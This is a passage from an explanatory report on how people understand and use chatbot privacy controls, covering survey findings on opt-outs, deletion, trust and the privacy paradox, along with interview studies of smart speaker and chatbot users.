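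People can also trust the law and still worry about their data. In Ireland, 65% of respondents were concerned about whether organisations, companies or the government properly protect their data, and 53% said that the law makes companies behave responsibly, so at least 18% must have held both views. They might think that the law makes most companies behave responsibly but still expect a few to leak data.

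### What people expect a setting to do

Malki and colleagues' survey of 211 British chatbot users tested whether people understand the controls they already have, which polls about confidence don't measure. It showed participants mock-ups of a settings page that copied common features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot but carried no company's name, so that opinions about a brand would not affect the answers.

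The first question was about opting out of training, and participants chose the most likely result from three options. Just over half (54.0%) correctly answered that the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36.0% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned, and 10.0% expected the company to keep training on their data regardless.

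After correcting for guessing among three options, about 31% knew the answer. If the rest had guessed at random, about 23% would have chosen each wrong option. Instead, 36% chose one and 10% chose the other, so many people must have believed that the setting works retroactively.

The mistake can lead people to use the setting too late. The setting protects only data that the company hasn't yet used. Someone who believes it can also remove a medical history from the model later has no reason to find it before typing that history into a chatbot.

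The mock-up's design may have contributed. Its switch was labelled "Chat history and training", wording from when one setting controlled both, and the word "history" may have made people think of past chats. OpenAI's current label doesn't mention history.

Participants made larger errors about deletion. They saw a "Delete all chats" button and a "Delete account" button and chose when each possible result would happen.

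| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Within weeks or months | Within years | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *After deleting chats:* company permanently deletes them | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 0% | 5.2% |
| *After deleting chats:* model loses what it learned | 31.8% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| *After deleting account:* company permanently deletes chats | 71.1% | 11.9% | 7.6% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
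| *After deleting account:* model loses what it learned | 33.1% | 12.8% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 46.0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic can take up to 30 days to remove deleted chats, so the best answers for those companies were "within weeks" or "within months". Of the 211 participants, 6.6% chose one of these. None chose "within years", the right answer for a Gemini chat that a human reviewer has read.

The delete button probably encourages this mistake. A deleted chat disappears from the user's list at once, and 90.0% correctly expected to lose access immediately. Most also assumed that the company's copy disappears at the same moment. People who use private browsing make a similar error when they assume that an empty history menu means Google has kept nothing.

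A 30-day delay in deleting a chat does most people little harm, but during that month a breach could still expose the chat or a court could demand it. The belief that deletion also affects the model is more serious. In some form, 52.6% held this belief, expecting the model to lose what it had learned at some point. Companies can't easily do this, because completely removing one person's influence would mean retraining the model without their data, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but Malki and colleagues found no widespread use of them for large language models in industry.

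"Never" is therefore the best answer for any particular model. "Within years", which few participants chose, is also defensible, because companies retire old models, and a successor trained without the deleted chats may not contain them. After the usual correction for guessing, about 37% knew that the model keeps what it has learned, close to the 31% who knew what opting out does. Both estimates may be too high, because the questionnaire began by defining model training, and the answer options mentioned patterns that a model learns from a user's data.

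People who know their legal rights may be especially prone to this error. Someone who has read about the GDPR's right to erasure could reasonably assume that a company must erase everything, including whatever its model has memorised. Malki and colleagues describe this as a problem for the law, because a company that deletes its copy of a chat may still not have fully complied.

Many people are also unsure about a more familiar privacy choice, which some websites present by asking visitors either to accept personalised advertising or to pay for access without it. When the ICO asked British adults about this "consent or pay" choice, 42% were not entirely sure what the options meant. Only 19% felt informed and 19% felt in control, while 24% felt sceptical. The choice appears on screen for every visitor, unlike a training switch in a settings menu, so making a control visible is evidently not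 enough to make it clear.

When Malki and colleagues asked participants for open-ended suggestions, 37 people asked for better design. Most of them wanted more detailed settings that were easier to find, such as automatic deletion or a way to change mid-conversation whether their chats could be used for training. Eleven wanted warnings before they shared something sensitive, and five wanted an incognito mode that didn't link chats to an email address. Many people misunderstand browsers' incognito mode, so a chatbot company would have to explain very plainly what data it would still collect in such a mode.

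### Knowledge or general distrust

Low confidence in safeguards could mean that people have learned how weak the safeguards are. It could equally mean that they distrust governments and large companies in general and would report low confidence about almost any product.

Americans' opinions about regulation have changed in a way that is hard to explain by people learning more. Pew Research Center asked the same question about the government in August 2024 and February 2026, and the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two polls.

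| Little or no confidence | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans, in the government | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats, in the government | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans, in companies | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats, in companies | 59% | 65% |

Democrats lost confidence in the government and Republicans gained it (both groups include people who lean towards the party). If the public had just been learning more about AI law, the two groups would probably have moved in the same direction. The national figure for companies stayed at 59% only because the shifts cancelled out. Some Democrats may have been responding to events, since the new administration revoked its predecessor's main order on AI. But a majority of each party lacked confidence in both years, whoever was in office, so party loyalty explains the changes better than it explains the low level of confidence.

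DuckDuckGo's results show that many people distrust AI companies without knowing much about them. Of its respondents, 43% knew none of the six facts about chat privacy and only 14% mostly or completely trusted the companies, so at least 29% knew none of the facts and did not mostly or completely trust the companies. Similarly, only 25% knew that the authorities can subpoena chats, so at least 23% had no trust at all in the government without knowing about that power.

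DuckDuckGo also claims that people like AI companies' privacy practices less as they learn more about them. Its published figures don't test this, because they don't compare people who already knew about training with people who had just found out. DuckDuckGo asked the same respondents about both facts and trust, so it could have published that comparison.

The British answers about settings are consistent with this. If people's distrust came from a belief that companies break their own rules, many would expect a privacy setting to do nothing. Only 10.0% of Malki and colleagues' participants did, and only 5.2% thought that the company would never delete their chats. Most errors were overestimates of what the settings do. The participants were chatbot users, who are probably more trusting than the public as a whole. Still, people seem able to distrust technology companies in general while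 trusting a particular privacy setting.

Irish opinion differs by age and class. People aged 55 and over were more worried than younger people about companies building and selling profiles of them, but felt less knowledgeable about their rights. In this older group, 52% described themselves as not that or not at all knowledgeable, so their worry is unlikely to have come from studying the law. Among people in higher social classes, 61% said that the law makes companies act responsibly, compared with 53% of everyone. Much of that gap comes from uncertainty, as only 13% of the higher group didn't know how the law affected them, against 20% overall. Without the "don't know" answers, the shares are about 70% and 66%, so class made little difference among people with a view.

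Greater awareness of rights doesn't necessarily bring greater trust. An ICO survey of more than 7,800 UK adults, published in August 2026, found that awareness of information rights had risen again. But MLex's *Trust in organizations' use of personal data declines, UK privacy regulator says* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of respondents said their trust in organisations using personal data had fallen over the past year. This doesn't show that learning about rights reduces trust, because news of data breaches could have affected both.

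Personal experience can also make people distrustful, even if they do not know the rules. In the ICO's 2025 survey, 56% of online adults said they had experienced some kind of data breach, and 35% of those people, or about one in five of all online adults, said they had lost trust as a result. A person whose bank details leaked from a shop may reasonably doubt that a chatbot company will protect their data any better.

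Trust also varies by institution. In Ireland, 70% of respondents to the *DPC Public Attitudes Survey 2025* (2025) trusted the Data Protection Commission, the national regulator, to uphold their rights, though the regulator commissioned the survey itself. British people trust technology companies least, according to a government tracking survey that Malki and colleagues cite. In New South Wales, 70% of respondents to a 2026 survey were concerned about the state government's use of AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *NSW privacy survey highlights concern over AI and data breaches*.

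General distrust can still be well founded, but it is a poor guide to particular decisions. People who think every company ignores its own settings have no reason to turn training off, even though the companies say this stops training on new chats. Distrust had opposite effects on participants in Malki and colleagues' study. One concluded that users are "our own first line of defence" and kept sensitive details out of prompts. Another saw no point in avoiding chatbots, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point".

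## Survey evidence on whether awareness goes with protection

Most chatbot users, including many who know about the risks, report doing little to protect their privacy. Malki and colleagues gave their 211 British participants a list of eight protective behaviours and asked which ones they had ever tried, and the average was 1.4. The table shows five of the eight.

| Behaviour | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
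| Deleted their chat history | 66 | 31.3% |
| Removed personal information from prompts | 57 | 27.0% |
| Read about chatbots' data handling in blogs, articles or forums | 55 | 26.1% |
| Read the chatbot's privacy policy or terms | 50 | 23.7% |
| Opted out of training | 15 | 7.1% |

The other three behaviours were using a private browser or a VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from), exporting the chat history, and signing up with an anonymous email address or a false name. The 211 people ticked an average of 1.4 behaviours each, or about 295 ticks in all. The five behaviours in the table account for 243 of these, which leaves only about 50 for the other three.

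Some items on the list don't limit exposure. Reading about data handling teaches people about it, and exporting a chat history makes a second copy. Without the two reading items, the average falls to about 0.9. People also delete chats to tidy a list or to hide a conversation from someone who shares their computer, so the share who did so to keep data from the company is probably below 31.3%.

The self-reported figure for reading the privacy policy is hard to believe. Malki and colleagues cite a UK study that put the click rate on privacy policies below 1%. They suggest that participants may have counted help pages and simplified notices as policies. Some may also have wanted to appear careful about privacy.

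### Knowing about the opt-out and using it

Of the 211 participants, 61 said they had known about the opt-out from training, and 15 had used it. That leaves 46 people, or 75% of the 61, who knew about it but had not used it. The paper also gives the share as three-quarters, but it prints the count as 41 out of 61, which would be 67%. The 41 is almost certainly a misprint, since only 15 people opted out.

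Of the 160 people who had thought about companies training on chats, at most 15 (9%) had opted out, compared with 25% of those who knew they could. Part of this gap is inevitable, because people can't use a setting they have never heard of.

These numbers invite a forecast. If all 211 had known about the opt-out and had used it as often as the 61 did, about 52 of them would have opted out, more than three times the actual number. But the estimate rests on 61 people, which gives a wide margin even for a random sample:

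1.96 × √(0.246 × 0.754 / 61) = 10.8 points

The true rate among people who know about the setting could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 35%.

A larger problem is that some of those 61 people may have learned about the switch because they disliked the idea of training and went looking for a way to stop it. Many of the other 150 participants have never minded training, and telling them about the switch would not give them a reason to use it. A quarter is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many of the 150 would opt out if told.

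Two other problems may instead have made the rate too low. Some of the 61 may have learned about the setting only from the previous question in the survey. If only 40 had already known, the rate would be 15 out of 40, or 38%. Opting out of training also used to mean losing chat history, and earlier interview studies found that some ChatGPT users left training on for that reason. OpenAI has since separated the two settings. Only an experiment that told some people about the training setting and not others could establish the true rate.

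The low uptake is less surprising given that only 19 participants were quite or very concerned about training. Malki and colleagues don't report how many of the 19 changed the setting, but most of those who left it alone had said they did not much mind.

### An odds ratio of 17.8

Malki and colleagues also examined which kinds of people took precautions. They built a statistical model for each behaviour, using 14 characteristics such as age group, education and frequency of use, and again reported the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

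The largest odds ratio for opting out was 17.8, for people who used several chatbots compared with people who used one. If 2% of single-chatbot users had opted out, their odds would be 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. The odds for people who used several would be 17.8 times as high, or 0.363, which is a probability of 0.363 / 1.363, or 27%.

An effect of that size would be remarkable, but the model had only 15 people who had opted out and 14 characteristics to explain them. A common rule of thumb asks for about ten people per characteristic, which would be 140 here. Models with so few cases tend to exaggerate, and one or two different answers could change the result a great deal. The paper prints no margin of error for the ratio, but its p-value of 0.002 allows a rough one, because that p-value corresponds to an estimate 3.09 standard errors from zero:

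- the natural logarithm of 17.8 is 2.88
- the standard error is 2.88 / 3.09 = 0.93
- the 95% range is e^(2.88 ± 1.96 × 0.93), or about 3 to 110

Other results for opting out look just as unstable. Weekly users had 0.09 times the odds of opting out that monthly users had, but daily users did not differ reliably from monthly ones. People whose education stopped at A-levels, the exams British pupils take at 18, had 7.8 times the odds of people with a bachelor's degree, but people with postgraduate degrees were no different from those with a bachelor's. Across all eight behaviours, 17 of the 112 tests were significant, compared with about six expected by chance alone.

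The result for people who used several chatbots is easier to believe because similar results appear on other measures. This group was also more likely to remove personal details (odds ratio 2.5), to read about data handling outside the privacy policy (2.5) and to sign up with false details (4.0). More of them had thought about training, so awareness and protection do go together here. Malki and colleagues suspect that technical skill plays a part. People who enjoy trying new software might well learn more about it and change more settings without the learning causing the changes.

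Every participant answered questions about both awareness and behaviour, so the link could have been tested directly. However, the models used only personal characteristics and patterns of use to predict behaviour, and the published figures do not compare what people did with how worried they were.

### Removing details at work and at home

Malki and colleagues asked whether people had ever removed personal information from a prompt, while Grosse and Ebert asked their British weekly users how often they did so. The 478 people who used chatbots both at work and in their leisure time answered twice.

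| How often people edited sensitive details | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entered nothing sensitive | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| Always | 22.3% | 13.0% |
| Sometimes | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Rarely | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Never | 18.8% | 25.8% |

Both at work and in leisure time, about half of the users either entered no sensitive information or always edited it. The difference between the two settings is clearer among users who had something sensitive to enter. Of the 428 at work, 31% always edited it and 26% never did. Of the 483 in leisure time, 21% always edited it and 41% never did. Someone asking about their own shaking hands is probably doing so in their leisure time, when users took less care.

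The statistical test treated the two columns as separate groups of people. When the same people answer twice, this usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Malki and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots for work were more likely to remove details (odds ratio 2.4). At work, the details often belong to a client or the employer, and someone could lose their job over a mistake.

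Grosse and Ebert found that 52.5% edited details at least rarely at work and 37.5% did so in leisure time, both higher than the 27.0% in the smaller survey. Weekly users have more occasions to edit than monthly users. The wording may matter too, since a scale from "always" to "rarely" suggests that most people edit details to some extent.

Grosse and Ebert then tested whether editing was predicted by comfort with technology, comfort with chatbots, age, gender, education, length of chatbot use or two questions about privacy concern. For work, they also tested whether the employer allowed chatbots. After they corrected for the number of tests, nothing reliably predicted editing in leisure time. At work only one item did, a statement about feeling uneasy with the privacy and security of one's chatbot. If the researchers numbered the answers in the order they offered them, from "strongly agree"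 to "strongly disagree", each step towards disagreement was associated with about 19% lower odds of frequent editing (95% range 9% to 28%).

Uneasy people probably edited a little more, but unease explained very little. The work model scored 0.035 on a measure of fit where 0 means the model explains nothing. Some of the characteristics overlapped, so their separate effects are hard to estimate, and Grosse and Ebert also suggest that their questionnaire may have missed what matters. Knowledge of the company's data practices might also matter. They asked all 906 people whether the company trained on their inputs and whether they could opt out, but they left the answers out of the models and did not report whether those who knew edited more.

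People also have to recognise a detail as sensitive before they can remove it. At least 92% said they never entered bank account numbers, passwords or passport numbers into a chatbot at work. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may not think of it as sharing sensitive data. That person could truthfully report entering nothing sensitive, so the top row of the table is probably too high.

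### Intentions and experience among American users

Surveys produce much higher figures when they ask people what they expect to do than when they ask what they have done. Gumusel and colleagues asked a convenience sample of 267 American users how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation with a chatbot. 41% said likely or very likely, 30% were neutral and 29% said unlikely or very unlikely. In the British survey, 7.1% had opted out of training. The two questions cover different actions in different countries, but the wide gap suggests that many of the Americans will never open their privacy settings.

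People who used chatbots once a day scored 0.92 points higher than the comparison group on the question about adjusting their settings, and those who used them several times a day scored 0.62 points higher. Demographics, length of experience and confidence made no reliable difference. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "very likely" to 5 for "very unlikely", but its average of 3.19 fits the percentages only if 5 means "very likely". On that reading, frequent users were more willing to adjust their settings.

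The most frequent users also felt better informed about chatbots' privacy practices, much as heavier users in the British survey scored higher on both awareness and protection. Gumusel and colleagues analysed the two answers separately and did not test whether people who felt informed were the ones who planned to act. On average, respondents leaned towards disagreeing that they reviewed the privacy policy or terms (2.38 on a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree).

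Gumusel and colleagues also report that frequent use went with greater comfort in sharing personal data, but this result mostly shows that the 20 people who used chatbots once a day were unusually uncomfortable. Every other group, including people who rarely used chatbots, scored about 1.3 points higher. The paper's finding that the heaviest users perceived more risk is uncertain because four of the five statements in its risk scale express trust, such as confidence that chatbots handle data responsibly. Unless the researchers reversed the scoring of those statements, a high score would mean less perceived risk.

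### Sharing health information

Answers about sharing health information depend heavily on who is asked. Among Gumusel and colleagues' respondents, 70.0% were hesitant to share medical information with a chatbot. Malki and colleagues asked people to imagine a fictional chatbot and assume that each kind of information was relevant to their task. Of these respondents, 27.5% were quite or very willing to share their health and medical history, and 20.9% were not at all willing. For banking details, 93.4% were not at all willing.

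*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from Pew's random panel, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 18% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. Of these health users, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

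About 1,190 people answered, so the margin of error is at least 2.6 points and the gap between 29% and 26% may be due to chance. The question also left out non-users, the people most likely to say no. Only 21% of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who felt more excited. AARP, the American organisation for older people, included non-users and found that 69% of older adults did not feel comfortable sharing health information or medical documents with a health-specific AI tool. Avoiding chatbots is also a form of protection, although the two surveys cover different ages and products.

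Many people who share medical information with AI tools say they are worried about its privacy. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026, most of them from a random panel. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health advice. Of these, 41% (13% of all adults) had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among those who had uploaded something, 65% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

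### The privacy paradox

People who say they care about privacy often do little to protect it, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox.

1. People say in surveys that they are concerned about their privacy.
2. The same people share personal details and leave the available protections unused.
3. People who really value something act to protect it.
4. Therefore people value their privacy less than they say.

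The claim that people are concerned holds up in most surveys, even if questions that list privacy as an answer inflate it. The claim about "the same people" often rests on weaker evidence, because a survey can report high concern and low protection without showing that the two belong to the same individuals. KFF's survey does show an overlap, and it also shows why an overlap can mislead. Its figures allow a comparison between concerned adults and everyone else:

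- Adults who were concerned and had uploaded medical information: 13% × 65% = 8.5% of all adults
- Share of the concerned 77% who had uploaded: 8.5 / 77 = 11%
- Share of the other 23% who had uploaded: 4.5 / 23 = 20%

Concerned people were about half as likely as others to upload their records. Most uploaders were still concerned, because concern is so common. The estimate is based on fewer than 200 uploaders, so the real gap could be considerably smaller, but its direction is inconsistent with a privacy paradox.

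The assumption that people protect what they value has drawn the most criticism. According to the privacy calculus, people weigh the benefit of sharing against the risk and share when the benefit seems larger. Someone frightened by a symptom may value privacy and still decide that an answer is worth more, which is no more a paradox than spending money one values. Protecting oneself also makes the service worse, as one of Malki and colleagues' participants found: "I feel the responses I get back are too generic".

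People can weigh the risks and benefits of disclosure properly only if they know roughly what they are giving up. A third of the British participants believed that opting out also removes what a model has already learned, and anyone who believes this will underestimate the risk of typing in a medical history. Barth and de Jong (2017), in *The privacy paradox*, reviewed the research and concluded that people disclose information either after weighing risks and benefits or with little assessment of the risk. Poor knowledge could therefore explain much of the gap between concern and behaviour, even if the concern is sincere. Resignation could also explain it, and in a survey resignation looks the same as not caring.

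Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, objects to the conclusion itself. He argues that the behaviour in these studies reflects decisions about risk in particular situations, while the attitudes are about privacy in general. A person who judges that one chatbot is unlikely to misuse one question has not said how much privacy matters to them or whether the law should protect it. His objection would hold even if concern and behaviour were unconnected. But it doesn't help predict who will take precautions, which requires knowing how strong the connection is.

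### Correlations across many studies

Researchers usually test the privacy paradox by asking whether people who are more concerned about privacy share less or protect themselves more. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017), a meta-analysis, pooled 166 studies from 34 countries with 75,269 participants. People with more concern used fewer online services, shared less information and took more protective measures, although concern did not predict use of social networks. People with more privacy literacy, meaning knowledge of data practices and how to limit them, also took more protective measures. These results held across gender, culture and legal system.

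This is the broadest evidence that awareness goes with protection, but the studies predate modern chatbots. How a study measures literacy also matters a lot, because self-ratings were a poor guide to knowledge in the survey of group-chat bots. A link between self-rated literacy and protection may therefore partly be a link between confidence and protection.

People who are more concerned about privacy tend to share slightly less. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, give the 95% range for the correlation in Baruh and colleagues' data as −0.18 to −0.07. If concern and sharing both follow a bell curve and the correlation is −0.125, near the middle of that range, about 46% of the more concerned half of people would share more than the typical person, compared with 54% of the less concerned half. Someone's level of concern would therefore be a weak predictor of what they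 type.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the paradox exists, and Dienlin and Sun wrote their article to dispute it. Yu and colleagues had found no statistically significant direct effect of concern on disclosure and took this as proof that there was none. Dienlin and Sun reply that a non-significant result can also come from data too imprecise to detect an effect. They re-ran the analysis and found that two of the statistics behind the claim were wrong. Yu and colleagues had also left out the indirect effect of concern, which changes what people intend to do and, through that, what they do. In Yu and colleagues' own data, the simple correlation between concern and disclosure was −0.063, with a range of −0.120 to −0.005, and people who saw sharing as riskier shared less (−0.165).

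Dienlin and Sun propose a fairer test, which is to decide in advance which correlations are too small to matter and then see where the range falls. They set this zone at −0.05 to 0.05. The range from Baruh and colleagues lies entirely outside it, so Dienlin and Sun reject the paradox on those data. The range from Yu and colleagues overlaps the zone, so they suspend judgement. With a threshold of 0.10 instead, the range from Baruh and colleagues would overlap the zone too, and neither set of data would settle the question.

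The threshold affects only whether the result is called a paradox. Both pooled estimates of the correlation between concern and sharing are negative and no stronger than −0.18, so many worried people could still do little to protect themselves. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a later meta-analysis of 305 papers, set out to resolve contradictory findings about the causes and effects of concern, so the averages probably hide large differences between situations.

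Pooling surveys does not show what causes what. Most of the studies behind Yu and colleagues' estimate questioned people only once and relied on self-reports. Dienlin and Sun add that age, sex and education could affect both worry and sharing. It is also unclear whether knowledge leads to protection, because people learn about settings while using them. Someone who opens a menu to delete an embarrassing chat and notices the setting that allows chats to be used for training would count as both aware and protecting their privacy, even though the wish to protect it came first.

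## Interviews on how people weigh the risks

A survey can show that a worried person has changed no settings, but it rarely shows why. An interviewer can ask why and follow up when an answer means something unexpected. For example, someone who would tick "not at all concerned" on a questionnaire may once have taken great care and then given up.

Interviewers typically talk to only about 20 people, choose them for their experience of a product, and stop when further interviews bring up nothing new. This is a good way to find out what reasons people have, but a poor way to measure how common each reason is. Even a random sample of 17 people would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points for an answer near 50%.

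Interviewers don't pick people at random, so counts from interviews describe only the people interviewed. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart speaker owners for *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, and 15 knew they could look up their past recordings. In Malkin and colleagues' survey of 116 American owners, 44.0% knew they could. Eleven of the 17 interviewees saw themselves as early adopters of new technology, who are more likely to explore an app.

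### Buying a smart speaker or refusing one

Lau and colleagues did their fieldwork in Michigan in the summer of 2017. The owners kept an online diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker, when they thought of using it but didn't, and when it activated by accident. The researchers then interviewed them at home, using the diary entries as prompts so that the owners did not have to rely on memory alone. The team also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker but decided against it, excluding anyone whose main reason was the price. The recruitment material did not mention privacy.

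Eight of the 17 non-users had decided against a smart speaker because of privacy, and they raised the subject before the interviewer did. The other nine did not think one would be useful enough. One of the eight accepted that a phone could listen too, but felt there was "no choice in the matter" with phones, whereas a speaker was easy to avoid.

None of the owners wrote in their diaries about holding back for privacy reasons. Six had experienced accidental activations and found them funny. In the interviews, 11 of the 17 said they had traded some privacy for convenience or were willing to. Another had never thought of a speaker as "having anything to do with privacy". The remaining five tried not to think about privacy, and one of them said she was afraid to find out how much companies knew about her. These five tended not to know about the speaker's privacy controls. Some of them knew little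 because the subject frightened them, though in a survey they would have looked like people who do nothing because they know little.

The interviews also help explain why so few owners use the controls. Eleven knew that a button switches off the microphones, but only two had used it, one of them mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Several doubted it worked. Nine said the first thing they would do to stop the speaker listening was unplug it, and one explained, "I understand how electricity works". Eleven owners had browsed their old recordings, mostly for amusement. Only two thought of the list of recordings as a way to protect their privacy, and only one had deleted anything.

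### How people picture a chatbot's answer

Drawings can show what people think training on chats is, which a yes-or-no question can't. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people for 60 to 90 minutes each in July and August 2023. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Bing's chatbot. Participants brought at least three of their own conversations, with anything too private removed, and explained what they had been thinking. They then drew how they thought the chatbot turns a message into an answer.

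| What the person thought happens | People |
| --- | --- |
| A message goes in and an answer comes out, by a process they could not describe | 4 |
| The chatbot searches the internet or a database for keywords and combines what it finds | 8 |
| A trained model generates the answer word by word | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues classified 18 of the 19 this way. Only the six people in the last row had a picture close to how a language model works. All six had a technical background, but so did three participants who drew one of the other pictures. Many chatbots now search the web, so the search picture is less wrong than it was in 2023. Still, someone who imagines only a search has little reason to expect the chatbot to learn from their question.

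The researchers also asked how the company uses messages to improve the chatbot. Eight people thought the company used their messages only to judge which answers were good. Ten thought it trained the chatbot on their messages, though two of these believed this training applied to a personal version that nobody else used. So only eight of the 19 clearly expected that their messages could affect the answers other people got.

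Companies use messages to rate answers, but they may also train on the conversations that users rate. One woman who thought companies used messages only for rating could not see how her postcode could ever turn up in a later answer.

Only three participants mentioned memorisation before the interviewer did. When the interviewer explained it to the other 16, four became more worried and most did not. Some said they had shared nothing sensitive, and others found the risk too abstract to imagine. One woman had given ChatGPT a false weight, so she would not have minded if it leaked. These answers support Malki and colleagues' suggestion that many people who have thought about training do not connect it with memorisation.

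One man had seen something like a leak himself when he typed a classmate's name into GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code, and it filled in the classmate's school ID number. When he later used ChatGPT to proofread an unpublished paper, he pasted in only a few sentences at a time.

### Vague questions get vague answers

Fifteen of Zhang and colleagues' 19 participants had taken some care with what they typed, by leaving out, disguising or falsifying details. One asked for career advice using the name of a different college in the same university system. Another removed the personal information from emails before asking ChatGPT to revise them, then put it back by hand.

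Withholding personal details takes effort and can make the answer useless. One man wanted financial advice and knew it would be better if he gave his family's income and number of children. He was uncomfortable sharing these, so he kept his questions general, got little help and ended the conversation. A woman who wanted help with her CV shared her work history because ChatGPT could not improve it unless she provided it.

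The same person may also choose differently from one task to the next. The woman with the CV would not upload her employer's data, which company policy forbade, and typed a summary of its structure instead. She would count as careful in a survey on whether people have ever removed personal information, but as careless in one on whether they have ever shared any.

In August 2023, users who opted out of training through the privacy settings still lost their chat history. OpenAI offered a form that let them keep it, but the link was in a help article and none of the participants found it on their own.

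Malki and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how common these reasons are in a larger group. Participants were asked two open questions, about the difficulties they faced in protecting their privacy and what might help, and 151 of the 211 gave a usable answer to at least one. Sixty-seven recommended protecting one's own privacy, mostly by typing less. They described replacing names with placeholders or rewording a question so that it didn't identify anyone. Only six complained that this led to worse responses, though others may have noticed without mentioning it.

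Most participants who cleaned up their prompts thought this was enough to protect their privacy, but seven people worried about what a company could infer from details that seem harmless on their own.

### Chatbots in place of a therapist

Some people may gain much more from sharing personal information with a chatbot than a better CV. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults in August and September 2024. All used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. Ten described professional care as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends to talk to and few therapists nearby, so keeping her problems from the chatbot would have meant going without help.

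Seven of the 21 interviewees wrongly assumed that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, or something like it covered their chats. One woman assumed that ChatGPT's terms promised confidentiality because therapists had always given her confidentiality forms to sign.

Kwesi and colleagues argue that people mistake a chatbot's humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability. Some conversations fit this argument, such as one in which a participant in Zhang and colleagues' study told Bing's chatbot that he missed his dead brother. The chatbot kept asking for memories, and the man said, "He wanted to know everything."

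Other participants trusted the chatbot because it was not human. A woman who had told ChatGPT about traumatic experiences felt safer because "it's not gonna judge me". A man thought therapists held back help to sell more appointments. A chatbot's friendly manner could keep people talking while the absence of a human listener removes their embarrassment. In Malki and colleagues' open answers, only two people said a humanlike conversation had caught them off guard, but others may have been influenced without noticing.

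Participants also disagreed about whether feelings are sensitive information. One woman felt less safe the more she wrote about her emotions. One man had discussed his weight with a chatbot because he did not want to burden his wife. He worried about hackers only if they could get a credit card number or information about his children. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for cases where people know that information is personal but can't easily picture how anyone would use it against them.

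People who feared hackers often left out names and other identifying details. Thirteen of the 21 participants feared that employers, insurers or other outsiders would see their chats, but this fear seldom led to precautions. Leaving out a name is an obvious defence against identity theft, but there may be no equally obvious way to stop an insurer from drawing conclusions about someone's state of mind.

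### Unread policies

Thirteen of Kwesi and colleagues' participants never read privacy policies, and only five had tried. Many said the policies were too long ("They're usually like 18 pages"). One woman said she had no time and "probably wouldn't notice anything suspicious anyway". A shorter policy would save her time but would not help her recognise a bad term. Several participants who skipped the policies advised other people to read them.

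In open answers collected by Malki and colleagues, 21 people thought companies were deliberately unclear about what they did with data, while four blamed the complexity of the technology. Many people asked for clearer information, but some doubted that companies would provide it honestly. Sixteen wanted laws or other outside controls, such as a ban on training AI on chats.

### "I have nothing to hide"

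Many of the smart speaker owners in Michigan said they had nothing to hide or were not interesting enough for anyone to spy on. But the people who had refused a speaker because of privacy concerns also said they had nothing to hide, though they still thought they had a right to privacy. A survey with a tick box for "I have nothing to hide" would not distinguish the two groups.

Owners often argued that Amazon or Google could not possibly store and search everything that every smart speaker picked up, because of the cost. Lau and colleagues reply that a company could still record everything one person said if, for example, someone compelled it to. Owners also said that the recordings would be dull even if the company did record everything. Lau and colleagues took the use of both arguments as a sign that the owners were less comfortable than they sounded.

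One man who used a chatbot for mental health support said that anyone who got into his data would "be disappointed because I don't do anything". He was imagining a person looking for secrets. But companies can sort customers with software whether or not anyone finds them interesting, and an advertiser could use his worries about his weight.

### Resignation and indifference

The idea of resignation comes largely from the American researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who wrote about "digital resignation" in 2019. Resigned people, unlike indifferent ones, want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to get it. Malki and colleagues, who cite this work, warn that observers can mistake resignation for apathy.

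Two of the speaker owners had once gone out of their way to avoid services that collected their data, but over time they found that the alternatives took too much work. "It was just too much to fight," one said. Both described their current feelings with the words "I don't care", which a questionnaire would count as indifference.

One way to tell the two apart is to offer an easy protection and see who wants it. Zhang and colleagues came close to this. Fourteen of their 19 participants had not known they could stop ChatGPT training on their chats. After hearing about the setting, most thought it was a good feature, and many wanted to use it even though they were not worried about anything they had shared. One woman wanted "the peace of mind". However, they said this after a long conversation about privacy, and nobody checked whether they later changed the setting.

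Inaction has other causes as well. Eleven of the people using chatbots for mental health support took no precautions, and the reasons they gave overlapped:

- seven put immediate relief ahead of possible harm later
- five thought precautions were pointless
- five hoped their data would help other people

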